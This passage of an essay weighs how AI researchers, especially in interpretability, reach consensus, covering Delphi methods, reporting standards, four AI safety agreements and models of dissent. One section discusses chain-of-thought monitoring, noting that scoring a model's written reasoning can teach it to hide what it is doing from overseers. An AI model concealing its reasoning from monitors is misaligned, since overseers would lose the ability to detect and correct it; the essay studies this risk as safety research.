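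No published experiment in machine learning appears to have followed the full protocol. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* lists 17 publications from adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics and none about machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk brought opponents together, but they made forecasts instead of running an experiment. Auditing games have opposing teams, but the teams don't represent rival theories.

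The argument over "interpretability illusions" would be a good candidate for such an experiment. The two sides disagree about whether the misleading patches in real models came from badly trained searches. In the following plan, which uses invented groups and numbers as an illustration, Group A thinks the problem is common even in well-trained searches, and Group B thinks it is rare.

They first need a measurement that doesn't depend on the word "illusion". For each direction, they measure how much a patch changes the output. They then remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and repeat the patch:

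surviving share = effect after removal / original effect

In the earlier network with three neurons, the misleading patch raised the output from 1 to 5, an effect of 4. Later parts of the network don't use the first neuron. Removing it from the direction leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the new patch has no effect and the surviving share is 0%. Patching the third neuron alone also raises the output from 1 to 5, but that direction doesn't include the first neuron, so nothing is removed and the surviving share is 100%.

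The arbiter is a laboratory that has not taken a side. Both groups approve a list of 60 tasks, and the arbiter secretly picks 20 of them at random. Group B writes the search procedure, so it can't later complain that someone trained the searches badly. The arbiter first tries the measurement on small networks whose workings are known. If the measurement is wrong for more than one in ten of these networks, the groups have to fix it before continuing.

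Group A predicts that the surviving share will be below 50% on at least 14 of the 20 tasks, and Group B predicts that this will happen on no more than five. They register these predictions along with the meaning of every possible result:

| Tasks with a surviving share below 50% | What both groups agree to conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Well-trained searches usually find directions that the model uses. Group A limits its warning to badly trained ones. |
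| 6 to 13 | Neither prediction was right. Both groups look for what the affected tasks have in common. |
| 14 to 20 | The problem is common even with good training. Group B withdraws its explanation. |

The arbiter runs the searches, and everyone publishes one joint paper with a separate comment from each group. Group B could still argue that "illusion" is the wrong word, since the plan doesn't address that question. It could also object to the choice of tasks, as the consciousness theorists objected to the choice of electrodes. But the models are open and the code is public, so anyone who doubts the result could rerun the plan on the other 40 tasks, which is easier than finding more patients with implanted electrodes.

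## What is a consensus statement worth, and when should a disagreement stay open?

A consensus statement is useful if readers can tell who agreed, what they agreed on and how good the evidence is. It can help outsiders act before a dispute is over. But it adds no evidence, and some well-known statements had little effect on what people did. On hard questions with little data, a field may do better if some researchers keep working on an idea that most of their colleagues have dropped.

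### How groups reach a formal agreement

In the 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The experts did not debate the question face to face, but after five questionnaires their answers lay between 167 and 360. This procedure became known as the Delphi method. A typical modern version has five steps:

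1. The organisers choose a panel and decide what level of agreement will count as consensus.
2. Each member answers the questions anonymously and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons.
4. Members answer again, and may change their minds.
5. The rounds continue until a statement reaches the threshold or the answers stop changing.

Suppose 20 specialists vote on whether every study of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should include a test on a random network. Consensus requires 75%, or 15 votes. In the first round, 12 agree, and several others object that the test would cost too much for large models. The organisers limit the statement to small models, and 16 agree in the second round. If the organisers had chosen the threshold after seeing the first votes, they could have picked 60% and announced a consensus that eight of the 20 rejected.

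Many organisers of Delphi studies leave themselves free to decide afterwards what counts as consensus. Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014 and found that 98 set out to measure consensus, but only 72 defined it, and 64 did so beforehand.

The Delphi method reliably brings answers closer together, but this doesn't show that they become more accurate. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate opinions in 12 of 16 comparisons, and ordinary discussion groups in five of eight. Woudenberg's 1991 review was less favorable. He thought much of the agreement came from pressure to conform, which anonymity reduces but does not remove, because members can still see where the majority stands.

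A consensus conference works faster and in public. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health used such conferences to answer medical questions. A panel of people who had not taken a side listened to specialists, wrote a statement within a few days and presented it to the audience for comment.

Kosecoff and colleagues (1987) compared patients' records at ten hospitals in Washington State from before and after several of these conferences. The statements reached many of the intended doctors but mostly failed to change how they treated patients. Lomas and colleagues (1989) found a similar pattern in Ontario after a Canadian statement recommended fewer caesarean births. More than 80% of obstetricians agreed with the statement, and a third said they had changed their practice because of it, but the caesarean rate barely departed from its earlier upward trend.

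### Do shared standards change what researchers do?

Some groups agree on how to report or grade research instead of on what is true. Lan and colleagues cite one such agreement, the biology checklist MIAME, as a precedent for interpretability guidelines. They also cite GRADE, from medicine, but don't discuss how well either worked.

A microarray experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Under MIAME, a reporting standard published in 2001, biologists should publish the raw data, the design of the experiment and how they processed the data. Leading journals began to require this soon afterwards. Piwowar (2011) examined 11,603 articles and found that the share with data in the main public databases rose from less than 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009. MIAME probably contributed to the rise, though funders and databases were also encouraging researchers to share data.

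Even journals with strict data-sharing rules did not always enforce them. Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) tried to repeat analyses from 18 microarray papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their data. They reproduced two analyses, partly reproduced six, and could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because data were missing.

GRADE is a system for rating medical evidence from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and is rated lower for problems such as bias or inconsistent results. A panel then decides separately how strongly to recommend a treatment. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) found that GRADE raised agreement between raters from about 0.3 to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It had a weaker effect on recommendations. Alexander and colleagues (2014) counted 289 strong recommendations in World Health Organization guidelines that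 used GRADE. Panels had based 160 of these on evidence they rated low or very low, which GRADE's designers discourage in most situations.

Both standards made weaknesses easier to see. Readers of a WHO guideline can tell when a firm recommendation has little evidence behind it, although GRADE doesn't prevent panels from making such recommendations. Standards for interpretability might have a similar effect, but journals would need to check whether authors had followed them.

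### Four agreements about AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the largest of the four. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back this one, although many researchers at American universities took part.

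Outside specialists commented on early drafts of the report, then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report describes disagreements in the research, such as whether AI will cause lasting job losses, but it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair, Yoshua Bengio. Readers can't tell who disagreed with a particular sentence. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its main effect so far may be on other documents. For example, Vishwarupe and colleagues support their argument for stricter conference rules by citing the report's finding that safety testing has become harder.

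Researchers first drew up the Singapore Consensus at a conference in April 2025. It lists research that companies and countries could share even while they compete. The latest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes several rounds of written and spoken comments from more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It aims to record "points of broad consensus", but its account of the process mentions no vote or threshold for agreement.

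The 2025 edition had three groups of priorities: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. In 2026, after a rise in misuse and accidents, the participants added a fourth, preparing society for failures. AI developers, like the obstetricians in Ontario, can agree with advice without following it. The participants also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use them.

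The third agreement concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and more than 35 other researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that people can often detect bad intentions by reading this text. They warned that future training could make the text less revealing, and asked developers to measure how well people could monitor it and publish the results. The paper gives a shared text with general caveats and doesn't list which author doubted which point.

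Findings from 2026 support part of the warning and part of the hope. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a team that included OpenAI researchers asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for similar instructions about its final answers. A model that can't easily control its reasoning should also struggle to disguise it. But Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that, because of an error, the code that scored Claude Mythos Preview during training had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Scoring the reasoning can teach a model to hide what it is doing, a risk that Anthropic's researchers had already warned about in a paper they signed.

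The fourth agreement is between people with very different expectations of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who had criticised InstaHide, then drafted a list of shared views, and the others edited it until they were satisfied.

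*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement, including that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that independent auditors should test advanced models, and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous. Under many points, each side explains what it still disputes. Both sides expect AI systems to beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but Kapoor and Narayanan think this will be weak evidence of whether AI can do the corresponding jobs. The *AI 2027* side considers some of the same benchmarks important evidence that AI research is close to being automated.

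The agreement did not settle the longer-term dispute. A guide on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. From the other camp, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Forecasts also kept changing. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a system that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

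The two camps also promised to develop measurements that would show which future is approaching. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper on ways to test AI outside ordinary benchmarks, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). None of its 18 authors co-wrote *AI 2027*, so it does not seem to be the promised joint work.

| Agreement | Who took part | How it treats dissent | What followed |
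|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Over 100 experts; panel nominated by 29 countries and three international bodies | Describes disputes in the research, but not who holds which view | Other groups use it as a source |
| Singapore Consensus | Over 100 people from 13 countries in 2026 | Participants comment, and the writers look for broad agreement | A revised edition after one year |
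| Chain-of-thought paper | More than 35 researchers from companies, universities and institutes | One shared text with caveats | New tests, and an accidental breach of the advice at Anthropic |
| Common-ground article | Three authors of *AI 2027*, two of *AI as Normal Technology*, and Carlini | Each side states its remaining objections | Forecasts moved; joint measurements still awaited |

The common-ground article is the most useful of the four for understanding the disagreement, although it had by far the fewest participants. The International AI Safety Report covers much more evidence and is a better guide to the research.

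### What can go wrong with a consensus statement?

People who disagree can often sign the same sentence if it is vague enough. The chain-of-thought paper asks developers to "consider the impact" of their decisions on monitoring. A company could consider it briefly, change nothing, and claim to have complied. Precise details don't always make a statement testable. The common-ground article names the benchmarks that AI systems might master by 2027 or 2028, but it says only that this is "possible", so the claim would not be wrong if it didn't happen.

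Organisers of a consensus statement can avoid vagueness by attaching a probability and a deadline to each prediction, as forecasters do. For policy, some vagueness may be worth accepting. The two camps in the common-ground article can support independent audits for different reasons, and a legislator doesn't need them to agree on when AI will surpass people.

Critics can also ask who chose the signatories. If conference organisers invite people who already share their concerns, broad agreement among the guests is weak evidence of agreement across the field. Nominations by governments make the choice depend less on the organisers' own preferences, but a government can stay away, as the United States did. The common-ground article comes from an even narrower group, and a claim that both camps accept could seem obviously wrong to researchers in neither.

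A large survey gives a better idea of how common a view is. Michael's survey of language researchers, for example, found much less faith in scaling than the respondents expected. A conference of well-known enthusiasts might have given the impression that such faith was common. Surveys have selection problems too, but readers can compare the respondents with the whole field.

Social pressure can make partial agreement look complete. A junior researcher may not want to delay a document that Bengio and senior government officials have approved. A company employee may worry about seeming opposed to safety. Anonymous votes would help, as would a published section for objections to particular points. The disclaimer in the International AI Safety Report spares contributors from having to defend every sentence, but it also hides dissent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has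 a similar disclaimer. Apollo Research combined the views of the paper's authors into one text that need not match any single author's opinion.

The most serious mistake is to count agreement between documents as extra evidence when they share authors and sources. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper. The Singapore Consensus also took many of its research proposals from the International AI Safety Report. If all three documents recommend the same research, that recommendation does not come from three independent groups.

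Experts who agree can also be wrong. Both camps in the common-ground article expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after the article appeared, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Mathematicians have not checked them all, and it isn't clear how much help the model had, but the shared prediction already looks doubtful.

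The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports evidence and agreement separately, so its writers can describe a finding as having "high agreement" but "limited evidence". That description would fit many claims about advanced AI. Using it would also show researchers where to look next, because few people have a reason to test a claim that everyone accepts, even when the evidence is limited.

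### Why might a field need people who disagree?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if its members don't all follow the most promising approach. An invented example shows why. Ten researchers want to explain how a model stores facts. They think there is a 70% chance that approach A is right and a 30% chance that approach B is. If an approach is right, the chance of success depends on how many people work on it:

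| Number of researchers | Chance of success if the approach is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |

If all ten choose A, their chance of finding the explanation is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. If eight choose A and two choose B, it is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50%, or 74.5%. The last two people on A only raise the chance of success from 85% to 90% if A is right, so they contribute more by working on B, even though they think it is probably wrong.

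Researchers who care only about working on the approach more likely to succeed would all choose A. Kitcher pointed out that a desire for credit can produce a better result. Suppose the successful team shares the credit equally. When everyone works on A, each person can expect 6.3% of the credit. Someone who leaves to work on B alone has a 9% chance of success and would keep all the credit. With eight people on A and two on B, everyone can expect about 7.5%, so nobody gains much by switching.

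A consensus statement can upset this balance if funders and reviewers start rewarding only A, which could happen even if everyone who signed it described A as only the likelier approach. The important question for a field like interpretability is therefore how people use the statement. A safety team that has to choose a method this year can sensibly choose A, but a funder with money for ten projects should usually keep some for B.

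### Can researchers share results too quickly?

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied a related danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Nobody in his model wants credit or hides anything. Researchers can still settle on the worse of two methods because they all hear the same bad news at once. The model works as follows:

1. Everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B is either slightly better or slightly worse, but nobody knows which.
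2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better.
3. Those who think B is probably better test it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
4. Researchers see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
5. This continues until everyone has abandoned B or is almost certain that it is better.

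To see how the update works, suppose B's success rate is either 60% or 40%. The odds that a researcher gives to the higher rate then change according to

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

where odds of 1 mean a belief of 50%. A test with three successes and seven failures multiplies the odds by 1.5^(−4), or about 0.2. Five successes and five failures leave them unchanged.

Four invented researchers sit in a circle in the order Kim, Lena, Omar, Rosa. B is better, but they don't know that. Everyone except Rosa initially favours B and tests it ten times. Kim is unlucky and gets only three successes, while Lena and Omar get five each. The table shows how strongly each person believes that B is better.

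| | At the start | After the first tests, if everyone shares | After the first tests, if people tell only their neighbours | After the second round, if people tell only their neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 55% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Lena | 60% | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| Omar | 70% | 32% | 70% | 92% |
| Rosa | 30% | 8% | 8% | 30% |

If everyone shares their results with the whole group, all four beliefs fall below 50%. Nobody tests B again, so nobody can discover that Kim was unlucky. If people tell only their neighbours, Omar doesn't hear about Kim's result and keeps testing B. He gets seven successes in the second round, which brings Lena back to B, and her later results can persuade Kim.

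In Zollman's simulations, communities connected in a circle were more likely to settle on the better method, B, than communities in which everyone shared results, though the fully connected ones decided faster. Communities did better when some members kept testing B for long enough, and limiting communication was only one way to achieve this. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that fully connected groups also did well if their members began with strong opinions and took longer to persuade. But combining strong opinions with limited communication made things worse, because the disagreement then lasted too long.

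Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused them, but most researchers dropped the idea after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers. The 1954 study had probably missed the bacterium because of the stain it used. Because so many people had reasonably trusted a large study, almost nobody was left to find its mistake.

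Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran Zollman's model with many other settings and found that his result applies less widely than it seems to. Limited communication helped noticeably only when the problem was hard, meaning that B was only slightly better than A, each test produced little data and the community was small. Outside this range, fully connected communities almost always found the better method too, and they found it faster.

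More data makes the original problem less likely because bad luck averages out. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in fewer than half of its tests is about 17% with ten tests and about 2% with 100. A field that can run larger experiments therefore has little to gain from keeping researchers apart.

Interpretability has some features of the narrow range, since it is a small field and differences between methods are often modest. But the model also assumes that everyone knows what success is and reports results honestly and fully. Interpretability researchers still argue about what a good explanation is, and many of their failed experiments go unpublished. Rosenstock and her co-authors question how far such models can guide real communities. The model supports keeping some people working on an unpopular method, but it is a poor reason to restrict the exchange of results.

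### Is interpretability too young for standards?

People who call standards premature worry that a young field will commit itself to methods it barely understands, and some evidence supports them. None of the method families that Lee and colleagues scored met all three of their scientific standards, so a journal that made all three compulsory today could reject useful work from every family. Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations of one network that all passed the same tests, so a standard under which only one of them counted as correct would be arbitrary.

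*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should favour SAEs that find similar features across training runs. It discusses critics who think this would discourage exploration, and others who expect researchers to move towards consistent methods without a formal push. It replies to the first group that single training runs are still useful for early exploration. The paper also reports that one kind of SAE already reaches a similarity of about 0.80 between runs, where 1 would be a perfect match. This makes the goal look achievable, but it doesn't show that consistent features are the ones a network uses.

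Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from a free-form start, but they think interpretability now has enough experience to begin drafting guidelines. They fear that if researchers wait, the literature will become too large and varied to organise. They also don't want anyone to rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it. They tried out a simple AI auditor, which checked a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. The explanation passed eight, including the one on causal tests. It failed the other two because nobody had repeated the search from several random starting points or checked what happened when two components seemed equally dispensable. A reader can still use the result, knowing that another run might find a different circuit.

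Whether a standard is premature depends on what it requires. Requiring authors to report their metric, random seeds and a test on an untrained network doesn't force anyone to abandon a method, and it should improve the data behind each result. In Zollman's model, better data makes early mistakes less likely. Requiring reviewers to accept only one definition of "feature", or only one way to find a circuit, would move everyone to the same approach while the evidence is still limited. MIAME is a standard of the first type, since it specifies what biologists should report but not how to run an experiment.

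Standards can also give graded results instead of a single pass or fail. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to the Association for Computing Machinery, which awards separate badges to papers when their data and code are available, when reviewers have checked these materials, and when other researchers have obtained the same results. Researchers with unusual methods could then publish without claiming to have passed every test. Researchers could also try Barez and colleagues' five-dimension evaluation framework in this graded form before any journal makes it compulsory.

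A field can gain from leaving a question open, as the history of SAEs shows. Google DeepMind's team reasonably gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025, but if every group had done the same, Jørgensen and Hansen would not have discovered how much of the poor steering came from bad labels.

Most groups can stop asking whether SAEs are the best way to detect a known concept, unless someone develops a new kind of SAE or a much better test. There is less reason to close the question of whether networks have one true set of features, because no experiment has come close to settling it and little depends on an immediate answer. For example, a company that needs a monitor next year can choose an ordinary probe now without answering that question.
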